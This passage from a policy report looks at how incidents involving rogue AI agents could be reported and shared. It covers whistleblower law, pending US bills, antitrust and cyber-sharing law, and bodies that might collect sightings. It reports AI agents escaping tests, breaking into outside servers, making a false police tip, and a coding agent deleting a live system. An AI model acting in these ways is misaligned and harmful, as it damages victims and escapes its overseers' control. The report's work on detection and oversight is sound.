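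An OpenAI security responder who saw the agents' message board on 27 June might well have been a covered employee, but agents exchanging notes on an internal server would hardly have looked like a specific danger to more than 50 people. The responder would have had a stronger claim to protection for reporting the board if OpenAI's published framework had required the company to stop such a test, because violating the framework also violates the Act. An older California law protects other employees who report suspected violations to the government, but they too need a violation to report.

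If an employer retaliates, the employee must show that reporting was probably a contributing factor. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have taken the same action without the report. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the person who reported every month, and normally share the reports with their directors every quarter. The quarterly sharing might have helped news of the message board reach decision-makers.

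The protection does not cover warning a victim or talking to a journalist. These provisions would not have protected the four people for telling Reuters about resistance to a wider investigation at OpenAI. In New York, the 2025 version of the RAISE Act prohibited retaliation against employees. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) has no section heading on employee protection.

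Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents, in California now and in New York from 2027. A hosting company could report an agent's behaviour this way without including the customer's records. But California must ask people who report why the incident qualifies, and neither a host nor the researchers who found DseWiki could easily answer that if no one had been injured. The state must review reports from developers but "may" choose whether to review those from the public.

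### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress and companies have proposed several federal reporting duties.

| Proposal | Who would report | What and when | Status at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Companies whose system cost over $100 million to train and earned at least $500 million the year before | Certain incidents outside structured testing, to Homeland Security within 15 days | In a House committee |
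| S. 5601 | The Pentagon's largest AI suppliers | Security incidents that pose an acute national security risk, within 72 hours | In a Senate committee |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Frontier developers | AI and cybersecurity incidents | In the House; one sponsor is rewriting it |
| Anthropic's draft | The largest developers, plus registered outside evaluators | Major safety incidents, to the Commerce Department; evaluators would report imminent risks within 72 hours | A private draft |
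| AI Incident Reporting Act | Developers of models that the Commerce Department selects | Dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents, within 7 days | Introduced in June |

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in, but the bill might not cover that incident. It applies only to systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic*, 2026). Supporters could argue that entering another company's live servers is not structured testing, whatever the agents were doing beforehand. Amending the bill to limit the exclusion to incidents that stay inside the test environment would be safer than relying on that argument.

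S. 5601 has a short deadline but covers few companies. The wiki posts would clearly not have met the threshold that The Vanguard USA describes, and a break-in at a foreign health portal might not meet it either.

The FRONTIER Act as introduced would have stopped states from imposing new incident reporting duties on AI developers. Its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, has since proposed keeping state laws that are stricter than the federal one. Her new version would also expand incident reporting, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes.

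Anthropic's draft makes one useful addition by requiring outside testers to report imminent risks directly to the government. Testers such as the two OpenAI partners that noticed its models overstepping would then depend less on the developer's decision to disclose. But the duty would apply only to an "imminent enumerated risk", which probably excludes most of the incidents they have seen. The draft would also override some state laws on incident reporting, which would benefit Anthropic by giving it fewer sets of rules to follow.

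Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would leave the thresholds to the Commerce Department, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Officials could then adjust them as they learned from incidents, but until they are set, no one can tell whether the bill would cover DseWiki.

The proposal that best fits the 2026 incidents is Senator Maria Cantwell's policy framework, which is not yet a bill. It would require developers to promptly report losses of control over autonomous agents and failures of critical safeguards, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026). As summarized, none of these proposals would require a cloud host or a bank to report an agent. The Stop Rogue AI Act would produce standards for tamper-proof logs of agents' actions, according to *New bill cracks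 down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026). Such logs would give victims better evidence, but Sabin mentions no duty to report what they contain.

This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by that date lapses. Lieu wants a vote on his bill before then. Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress, but President Trump could veto what they pass.

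### How broad should the duty be?

Lawmakers chose high thresholds partly to avoid receiving too many reports. Suppose a developer runs 10 million agent sessions a day, and an agent breaks a significant rule in one of every 100,000. That developer alone would have 100 incidents to report a day, or 36,500 a year. Officials would struggle to read all the reports, and could miss one about a rogue agent among thousands about agents that had opened the wrong file.

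Companies also object to the burden of reporting. CIRCIA's final rule is late partly because they have complained about its scope, its expense and its overlap with other rules. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face might require reports under several laws, each with its own definition and deadline, while the staff who had to write them were also trying to stop the intruder.

Broad duties can also make reports less informative. A company that expects a lawsuit will have lawyers write the report, who will include as little as they can. If the reporting deadline starts with a "reasonable belief", staff may hesitate to write down what they suspect.

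These are good arguments against requiring a full report on every incident, but a law could ask for less detail about less serious ones. For example:

| What the agent did | What the developer would do |
|---|---|
| Reached an outsider's systems or data without permission | Tell the victim within 24 hours and the government within 72 |
| Escaped its test environment but stayed on the developer's network | Report to the government within 15 days |
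| Came close to either, or broke a lesser rule | Send the government a count every quarter, with a few examples |

If one in 100 of the hypothetical developer's incidents reached an outsider, the developer would file about one urgent report a day instead of 100. The near-misses would still show whether a type of behaviour was becoming more common. NIS2 already lets organisations, including those it does not otherwise cover, report near-misses voluntarily.

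Such a system would not necessarily have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. If OpenAI had treated the message board it noticed on 27 June as an escape within its network, the report would have been due on 12 July, the second day of the attack. With a 72-hour deadline, officials would have received the report by 30 June, but to prevent the break-in they would have had to see a danger that OpenAI's staff had missed. The benefit to victims is more certain. Leitner could have heard about the agents on his wiki in June, and the managers of the Medicare portal could have changed their passwords within a day of OpenAI's discovery.

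Legal protection could make developers' reports more candid. CIRCIA keeps reports out of court, but plaintiffs can still use the underlying facts if they obtain them another way. An AI law could give the same protection to reports filed on time, and withdraw it if the developer had not told the victim.

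## Sharing between rival companies: antitrust and information-sharing law

None of these reporting laws would require a company that spots a rogue agent to warn its competitors, even though those competitors may hold the rest of the evidence. An agent that loses its account at one cloud provider can sign up with another, and a developer that sees strange requests in its logs may need to ask rival developers whose test produced them. Lawyers are wary of such conversations because antitrust law restricts what competitors may tell each other.

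### What competitors may tell each other

The main US rule, section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Agreements between competitors to fix prices or divide up customers are illegal whatever the reason. Courts judge most exchanges of information less strictly, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits, but an exchange can also be evidence of a secret agreement. Anyone who loses money through a violation can sue for three times the amount lost.

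| What competitors exchange or agree | Usual treatment in the United States |
|---|---|
| Current or future prices | Highly suspect |
| Capacity, such as how many GPUs each will install | Suspect, because it can help them restrict supply |
| Release dates and training plans | Suspect, especially if they agree on a delay |
| A joint refusal to serve a customer | Can be an illegal boycott |
| Addresses, malicious code and software flaws used in an attack | Usually tolerated |
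| How a past test went wrong | Usually tolerated if it leaves out future products and plans |

For cloud hosts, the main antitrust risk is a joint refusal to serve a customer. One host can tell another that a customer's server has been attacking hospitals, and the second host can decide for itself to close the account. But if several large hosts agree in advance to close any account that one of them names, they are jointly deciding whom to serve. An agent could not sue them, but an honest software company they mistook for an agent could. Email providers handle a similar problem with shared lists of spam addresses, which each provider is free to ignore.

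Developers have a different problem, because a full account of an incident can reveal an unreleased product. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* notes that roughly 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face incident ran on an internal OpenAI research model. If OpenAI had privately given Anthropic and Google a full account, it would have revealed how capable that model was. It could have left out the model's capabilities and still explained how the agents escaped through its package store, and that explanation would have been more useful to other developers.

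### Whether the 2014 statement still stands

In April 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, announced that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to violate it. They reasoned that such information is technical. An attacker's IP address, for example, does not reveal a company's prices, output or costs to a rival.

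The statement still stood in September 2026. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, treated it as current and was considering whether to update it for AI, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. But in December 2024 the agencies withdrew their more general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. They were still working on new ones in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

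The 2014 statement is agency guidance, not law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that courts may find such guidance persuasive, but that it governs only the agencies' own discretion. State authorities and private plaintiffs can still sue. A company that wants more certainty can describe its plan to the Justice Department and request a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge the plan.

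Private lawsuits became a more obvious risk that September, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. Four chatbot subscribers filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies made paid subscriptions less valuable by agreeing to slow development, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Unlike an agreement to slow down, a warning to a rival about an attacking server does not look much like an agreement to restrict output.

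Enforcers have distinguished between security cooperation and a coordinated slowdown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption for a coordinated slowdown. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said the request sounded like "moat digging", an attempt to keep out challengers. Woodward, however, offered to meet any laboratory with a concern, and said none had asked for a meeting. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the antitrust division, thinks genuine security cooperation needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it.

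### What the 2015 Act protects

Congress gave companies firmer protection in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The Act protects the sharing of "cyber threat indicators", meaning information needed to describe or identify things such as malicious scanning, a security flaw, a way of exploiting one, or the harm an incident caused. The definition also covers any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat, as long as no other law forbids disclosing it. The Act defines a cybersecurity threat as an action on or through a computer system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security of a system or its data.

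A company may share indicators with another company for a cybersecurity purpose "notwithstanding any other provision of law". This overrides privacy laws that would otherwise restrict the sharing, but the company must first remove personal information it knows is not directly related to the threat. Exchanging indicators, or helping another company investigate a threat, is also not an antitrust violation. This exemption does not cover price-fixing, boycotts, or exchanging customer lists or information about future competitive plans.

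Courts must dismiss lawsuits against a company for sharing or receiving indicators in the way the Act allows, but not lawsuits over the incident itself. If OpenAI had sent Anthropic technical details of the Hugging Face break-in, for example, Hugging Face could still have sued OpenAI over the break-in. The Act also protects legal privilege, a benefit listed in Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*, but only for material given to the federal government. A developer that sent a rival its lawyers' analysis might therefore lose the right to keep that analysis out of court.

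### An address, a transcript and a lawful purchase

The network address of an attacking agent is clearly an indicator. The Act's definition of a threat covers actions by both people and programs, so a company does not need to know that the attacker is an agent. The address may belong to an innocent person whose machine the agent has hijacked, but the company can leave it in the warning because it is directly related to the threat.

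The Act only partly covers a transcript that shows the agent's aims. Commands that exploit a flaw fit the Act's definition. The agent's explanation of why it wanted the data would probably have to count as another attribute of the threat, a category that does not override other laws. A cloud host that somehow had the transcript could therefore share the commands, but its duty of confidentiality to customers might stop it from sharing the reasoning. A developer sharing a transcript of its own test has no customer to protect, but the Act still would not cover passages unrelated to a cybersecurity threat. Anthropic's false tip to the Philadelphia police, for example, was harmful but probably didn't threaten the security of any computer system.

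An agent probably falls outside the Act if it attacks nobody and pays for its servers lawfully, for example with money from programming jobs. Its purchases may break its developer's rules, but they do not harm the security of the host's system. Signing up under a false name probably would not bring it under the Act, which excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service. A host could argue that the agent must have defeated somebody's security to escape, which would make its new address an attribute of that earlier threat. That argument would be much stronger if a developer had already reported an escape.

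Even without the Act's protection, the host could warn another host. US law generally lets it pass on account records, and antitrust law would probably allow a warning that left the other host free to decide how to respond. But the host would have no special defence if the customer turned out to be a person and sued.

### A law that keeps expiring

The Act was in force at the start of December 2026, but due to expire on 11 December. Congress originally gave it ten years and has since kept it going with short extensions:

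| Period | Status |
|---|---|
| Until 30 September 2025 | In force |
| 1 October to 11 November 2025 | Lapsed during a government shutdown |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force |
| 31 January to 2 February 2026 | Lapsed |
| 3 February to 30 September 2026 | In force |
| 1 October to 11 December 2026 | In force under a stopgap funding law |

Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* notes that the February renewal was retroactive to the original expiry date. The Act was therefore in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and when the German wiki posts appeared, so its lapses cannot explain any lack of information-sharing about those cases.

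The defence bill that the House passed would extend the Act to 2035 and add a definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The Senate had not begun debating its own version by early November. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the Act, insists that a long renewal include a provision on free speech.

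Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a separate antitrust exemption for AI companies. It would cover information about loss of control over AI systems, among other risks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*, which also cites an unnamed source as saying that Congress had added it to the defence bill. If the final text is that broad, it could protect a warning about an escaped agent that had not yet attacked anyone. Companies would have to prove that they qualified and give the Justice Department written notice before any coordinated action, according to the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026). The notice would need to be very short to be practical in an emergency.

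### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Some of the largest developers already have a private channel. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, signed a voluntary agreement to share information about AI risks. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may share three kinds of information:

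- weaknesses in models, including jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards;
- threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models;
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including model autonomy.

Recipients may use what they learn only for nine listed purposes, such as detecting threats, testing models and planning for incidents. This limit reduces antitrust risk because a company may not use a rival's warning to plan its own products.

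An agent that breaks into an outsider's server does not fit neatly into any of the three categories, though a developer could probably report the break-in as a weakness or as evidence of autonomy. The victim would usually be outside the Forum, so it would not receive the warning.

Members have used the agreement. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* mentions collections of jailbreaks, security flaws and safety protocols. But public sources do not show that members used the agreement in any of the 2026 rogue agent incidents.

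In some cases the companies had nothing to share in time. Microsoft and OpenAI held most of the evidence about DseWiki between them, but Microsoft apparently never noticed the agents. Google, Meta and Anthropic all had incidents in tests involving the same outside firm, Irregular. Anthropic found its first three by searching 141,000 old transcripts, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. It disclosed them on 30 July, too late to help Google avoid its incident in May. A private warning that named Irregular might still have led other members to check their tests sooner. Anthropic has not said publicly whether it sent one.

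### European competition law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and less formal coordination between companies that restrict competition. European rules on sharing information are in some ways stricter than American ones. If a company tells a competitor its future prices even once, both may be liable unless the recipient objects. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover.

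Sharing technical warnings is much safer. The NIS2 directive requires member states to let organisations voluntarily share information about threats, flaws and near-misses, but it has no antitrust exemption like the one in the American Act. A group of European hosts would have to judge for itself whether its arrangement was lawful, and would be wise to let each host decide which customers to serve.

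### Legal risk or commercial reluctance?

An article in Just Security attributes the lack of cooperation against distillation, in which a competitor copies a model's abilities by collecting its answers, to fear of antitrust law. But Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies were already sharing information about distillation through the Forum in April. Both accounts may be partly right, since telling a rival about a suspected copier carries less legal risk than agreeing to cut the copier off.

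Data Protection Report's *CISA 2015 is reauthorized until January 2026* (2025) says that companies kept sharing information when the 2015 Act first lapsed, although they had to reassess the risks. This suggests that antitrust risk is not the main obstacle. The subjects they share also suggest a commercial motive. Jailbreaks and distillation are attacks on the members' own products, so a company gains by exchanging information about them. Disclosing a break-in by its own agent would mainly help others and embarrass the company.

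Public reports of incidents involving AI agents often omit technical details that antitrust law gives companies little reason to withhold. The security company Manifold examined 59 public incidents in which agents did harmful things their operators had not intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that only 12% of the disclosures gave the exact model and version, and 24% fully explained the cause. The median delay before disclosure was 70 days. Manifold sells AI security, so it has a commercial interest in these findings. Some companies may not have known the cause or may have withheld details for safety, but an antitrust exemption would not have made their reports more complete.

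Companies have legal worries besides antitrust. According to the Forum's brief, sharing declines when participants fear penalties, lawsuits or competitive disadvantage, and a developer has good reason to fear a lawsuit over the incident itself. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company needed no antitrust waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety, which weakens the case that antitrust law was limiting the three companies' cooperation.

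The evidence suggests that commercial reluctance, including fear of blame, limits sharing more than antitrust risk does. This is not conclusive, because the Forum's exchanges are confidential and members may have shared more than outsiders know. Antitrust risk may matter more to cloud hosts, which have no agreement like the Forum's and would often be warning each other about customers.

Even a small legal risk can stop a company from sharing a warning if it gains nothing from sharing. Suppose a warning would save each of the Forum's five other members $1 million. Preparing it would cost the sender $50,000 in staff time, and a one in 1,000 chance of a $20 million lawsuit would add an average of $20,000. The other members would gain $5 million in total, while the sender would lose $70,000. An antitrust exemption would cut that loss to $50,000, but the sender would still have no reason to share.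 Members could provide one by giving warnings only to companies that contribute their own.

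## Candidate bodies for collecting sightings

The Frontier Model Forum's agreement connects six developers, some of which also run clouds or honeypots, but it includes no banks and few other hosting companies. A self-sustaining agent could leave traces with a small hosting company, a bank and a security firm that never share information with each other. A clearinghouse that received reports from all three could connect those traces. Several existing bodies already do part of this work.

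### What a second and third report add

Suppose that among accounts odd enough to report, there is one rogue agent for every 1,000 ordinary customers. A host, a bank and a honeypot operator each look for one sign. The host looks for a server that runs its GPUs at full load day and night, the bank for an account that pays for little besides hosting, and the honeypot operator for an address that probes its decoys. Each sign appears with half of rogue agents and a tenth of other customers, so it is five times likelier if the account belongs to a rogue agent. Each one therefore multiplies the odds by five:

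| Signs found | Odds | Chance that the account is a rogue agent's |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| One | 5 to 1,000 | 0.5% |
| Two | 25 to 1,000 | 2.4% |
| Three | 125 to 1,000 | 11% |

An investigator with only one of the three signs would have to check about 200 accounts to find one agent, but with all three signs, checking nine would be enough. An observer who has seen only one sign has little reason to act alone on a half-percent chance that the account is an agent, and would probably do nothing.

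Multiplying like this works only if the signs are independent, and they may share a cause. Suppose ordinary customers who run AI models around the clock also spend nearly all their money on hosting, so that the bank's sign appears whenever the host's does. The bank's report then adds nothing, so the three signs count as two and the chance of a rogue agent is 2.4%. If all three companies had copied the address from the same blocklist, their reports would count as one sign and the chance would be 0.5%. If the signs overlap only partly, the bank's sign might still be twice as likely with a rogue agent as with an ordinary customer once the host's is known, which gives 5 × 2 × 5 = 50 to 1,000, or about 5%. A clearinghouse therefore needs to know why each observer became suspicious, because a bare list of flagged accounts would mislead it.

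The reports must also concern the same agent. The bank knows the card number, while the honeypot operator knows only an internet address. The host has both, so its report would connect the other two. Without the host's report, the other two would match only if the agent had also logged in to the bank from that server.

### Who reports to whom

The table compares nine candidates on the same questions. CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is the part of NIST that tests AI models. The Super Intelligence Force is a White House task force that President Trump announced on 4 October 2026.

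| Body | Who may report | Who must | Observers it reaches | Can it verify? | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI and the NSA's AI security center | Developers and testers | Nobody | Developers | Mostly by asking the developer | No incident reports so far |
| Super Intelligence Force's planned process | Developers | Developers, according to the White House | Developers | Undecided | Undecided |
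| CISA | Anyone | Few companies until the CIRCIA rule takes effect | Victims and security firms | Partly, by helping victims investigate | Alerts and technical advice |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Anyone | Frontier developers | Developers and the public | Mostly from what the developer sends | A yearly anonymised summary, from 2027 |
| EU AI Office | Developers, whistleblowers, companies that build on the models | Developers of models with systemic risk | Developers | Yes, it can demand documents and test models | Nothing routinely |
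| CERT-In, India | Anyone | Most organisations, about cyber incidents | Clouds, banks and developers, about attacks | Yes, it can demand information | Advisories and some findings |
| Loss of Control Observatory | Nobody files; it collects posts | Nobody | People who use AI | Only from the transcript | Counts and analysis |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone | Nobody | Journalists and the public | Editors check published sources | Every incident it accepts |
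| OECD monitor | Nobody files; software collects news | Nobody | Journalists | No | Every incident it finds |

As far as public sources show, no existing channel receives sightings from cloud providers, banks and developers together. India's CERT-In comes closest, because its 2022 rules require service providers, data centres and companies to report cyber incidents within six hours, and this may cover all three kinds of observer. But the rules apply to attacks on computer systems, so a bank that only suspects a customer is an AI agent would not have to report it.

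A US government coordination group includes some of the organizations that could observe rogue agents. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) describes a July arrangement in which AI developers and providers of essential services, including financial institutions, share information about software flaws that AI models have found. They could use the same contacts to compare sightings of rogue agents, though there is no public sign that they do.

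### The federal route

Three of the ten practices in the October guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA concern reporting. As National Law Review summarises them, a developer should:

- tell everyone whose systems its agents compromised or exploited, even if they were not the final target, and give their security staff timelines and transcripts;
- make any report the law requires, for example to CISA, and then voluntarily tell CAISSI and the NSA's center about incidents and near-misses;
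- publish information when and where it is required to.

The voluntary reports should focus on the damage, what the agent did without permission, and why it did so. Victims can rarely explain why the agent acted as it did. With enough reports, CAISSI could see whether agents from different companies were escaping in the same way. Hoefer adds that near-misses can show which safeguards repeatedly come close to failing, not just what failed in one accident.

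The guidance mainly addresses organisations that train or test agents, so it does little to bring in other observers. NIST, NSA and CISA ask each developer to open a channel for reports from affected outsiders. That would help a victim who knew which developer made the agent, but anyone else would have to try each developer in turn. The agencies also leave common severity scores to future work and tell developers to set their own, which will make reports from different companies harder to compare.

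NIST plans more work. In November it published Internal Report 8621, on a May workshop with over 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists information sharing, evidence collection and a clearer division of responsibilities among the subjects that still need attention. In its slides for the workshop, the Frontier Model Forum distinguished formal reports to a government body from a continuing exchange of information in several directions. A clearinghouse would need both, because it can help a host catch the next agent only if it sends information back.

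The White House's Super Intelligence Force was blunter, telling developers in October to disclose incidents immediately. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's leaders warned they would not tolerate "delayed notification." UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* cites an Axios report that the task force called disclosure a national security duty, but notes that the report specified no penalties or way of checking compliance.

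On 15 October the task force adopted its charter and assigned the reporting process to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. The process is meant to give the government early warning of hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. Its reports would therefore cover both rogue agents and human misuse, and would need a field to distinguish them. The task force's 120-day deadline for its work falls in mid-February 2027.

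The task force's leaders have said more about what they want than about how they would get it. Jay Clayton, the chair, said in October that they were considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Scott Kupor, a vice chair, wants the government to be able to check companies' claims independently, possibly with help from outside auditors, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. On 12 November, Michael told the task force about his progress on reporting standards, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Public sources do not show a finished process by the start of December.

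At the same meeting, officials urged agencies to go easier on companies after cyber incidents, but accounts differ on which companies. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying Bloomberg, describes limits on liability for 12 months that would encourage AI companies to report. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for companies whose defences AI has overwhelmed, and CNA also mentions providers of critical infrastructure. Relief for victims should lead to more reports of break-ins, but only relief for developers would make it safer to admit whose agent was responsible.

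CAISSI may struggle to use what it receives. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. At a hypothetical $250,000 per employee, the whole budget would pay for only 40 people. In November, the center had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had asked the center's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear political interference with the findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more money. Developers and victims deciding whether to report to the center voluntarily have little evidence yet of what would happen to their reports.

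### California, Brussels and the cyber agencies

California may widen SB 53, which misses most of the 2026 incidents. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that in November a panel of four experts recommended broader reporting and a deadline of 48 hours instead of 15 days. The panel also wants to extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, who include some of the people best placed to notice a badly contained test. Legislators can propose bills from 7 December. Neither that article nor Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) mentions a reporting duty for hosts or banks.

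The panel also proposed letting the state order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model. An official with that power would need early and complete reports, but a developer might report less if a report could lead to a shutdown. The risk of a lawsuit has a similar effect. In the same week as the panel's report, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its agents' attacks.

The EU AI Office is better equipped to verify a report, since it can demand documents from a developer and test the model itself. But it hears mainly from developers and shares little. The European Commission would not even say when it had received the report on the German wiki.

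National cyber agencies have more contact with victims and can compare their cases. CERT-In, for example, noticed the repeated use of a credential, which a report on any one operation could not have revealed.

Each of these bodies mostly sees incidents in its own territory. If an American developer's agent rented a German server and broke into an Indian company, three governments might receive reports under three different definitions of an incident. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* argues that such differences leave gaps in what countries tell each other, and that escalation must happen early enough for countries to help contain the incident together. The US–China channel connects only two governments, so it does not fill these gaps.

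### Collections built from public posts and news

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's Loss of Control Observatory can collect sightings without anyone's permission because it uses transcripts that people have posted online. It found 698 credible incidents, about one for every 260 transcripts. People mostly post conversations that surprised them, so this ratio doesn't show how often AI systems misbehave. The count could also rise just because more people are posting.

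A transcript can show what a model wrote, and sometimes what it did, but an outsider may be unable to tell whether the user provoked the behaviour or edited the text. The Observatory is still useful as an early warning, because if models increasingly deceive their users, similar behaviour by agents that nobody is watching becomes more plausible.

The AI Incident Database takes submissions from anyone, and its editors link each incident to published reports. The OECD runs a monitor that uses software to find incidents in news articles. Both are open and cover many countries, so they are good for studying patterns over several years. But incidents mostly reach them after journalists have learned of them. Neither could have recorded the German wiki as OpenAI's work until September, and both may repeat the press's mistakes.

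The volunteers who searched for more wikis, by contrast, found activity before it was news. A clearinghouse could take reports from such people and ask site owners for the logs that would confirm them. It would also have to expect hoaxes and reports written by agents, like the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

### A proposal for an independent monitor

Bollinger and colleagues propose an international monitoring body that no single government would control. It would start from public information, work with AI companies, and get access to private data through AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models. They think it could begin now with money from philanthropists, and they call lasting funding from outside the AI industry the single most useful step.

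There is good reason to insist on independence. A METR staff member told California senators that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs", Jefferson Public Radio reports. Philanthropic funding could be unreliable too, because a monitor of rare events may find nothing for years, and a donor could lose interest just before the monitor was needed.

Access is the harder problem. The paper claims that its three preferred methods do not depend on developers or intelligence agencies, which is convincing for posted transcripts but much less so for agents' requests to hosted models. Public domain-name and hosting records can show that a server exists, but not normally which model it is calling. The paper itself describes such monitoring as close to signals intelligence, concedes that many of the most revealing traces are private, and recommends data-sharing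 agreements with cloud and other infrastructure providers. Until a host signs one, the monitor could collect clues but could rarely confirm a sighting.

The planned link is also weak, at least in the United States, where CAISI is small and in disarray. Britain's institute has more money, but it could see most of the relevant records only if American companies cooperated.

Bollinger and colleagues would also spend much of the early effort on legitimately deployed agents that exceed their limits, because this requires no new capability. Their example is a coding agent at Amazon's cloud division that was given a routine bug fix to make in December 2025, then deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. This is a sensible priority for a new body with little money, but it would leave self-sustaining agents for later.

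### Legal powers or openness

Other proposals rely on the state, which can compel developers to act in ways an independent monitor cannot. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would have developers notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, so the agency could coordinate an emergency response. The agency could demand the information it needed to investigate, and then require other developers to strengthen their security. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, use the Hugging Face case to argue for stronger information-sharing requirements.

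Developers sometimes report incidents voluntarily. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found no information on any framework at Anthropic for reporting serious incidents. Less than a year later, Anthropic told the government about its model's visa applications. But a company that reports voluntarily can stop at any time, and an observer with no connection to the agent has less reason to report.

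The main drawback of a government body is secrecy. It could compare reports with intelligence and banks' filings, but might then be unable to tell a host what it had found. It might also answer to officials who want to protect the country's AI companies. An independent body could publish its methods, mistakes and totals, so outsiders could judge whether a year with few reported sightings was evidence of few rogue agents.

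Aviation offers a compromise. Since 1976, NASA, which does not regulate aviation, has collected confidential safety reports from pilots and others for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US air safety regulator. NASA removes names before publishing the reports, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. An AI version might bring in more candid near-miss reports, but anonymity would protect AI developers less than it protects pilots because there are so few developers. For example, readers could still identify OpenAI from an account of the Hugging Face break-in that left out its name.

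US law also divides the evidence. Hosts can volunteer account records more freely to a private clearinghouse than to the government, while banks can send their reports only to the government. So neither a private clearinghouse nor a government body could collect all three signs in the worked example from voluntary reports alone.

They could divide the work. A private clearinghouse could match the host's report with the honeypot's, which would raise the chance of a rogue agent to 2.4%, and pass the account name to FinCEN. The clearinghouse would have to be independent of the government, since a court might object if the government had set it up to get around the limits on hosts. FinCEN could then search its own files for a matching bank report. Finding one would raise the chance to 11%, and finding none would lower it to about 1.4%. FinCEN could not tell the clearinghouse whether it had found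 a match, but it could alert investigators, who could use legal process to get the server's contents from the host.
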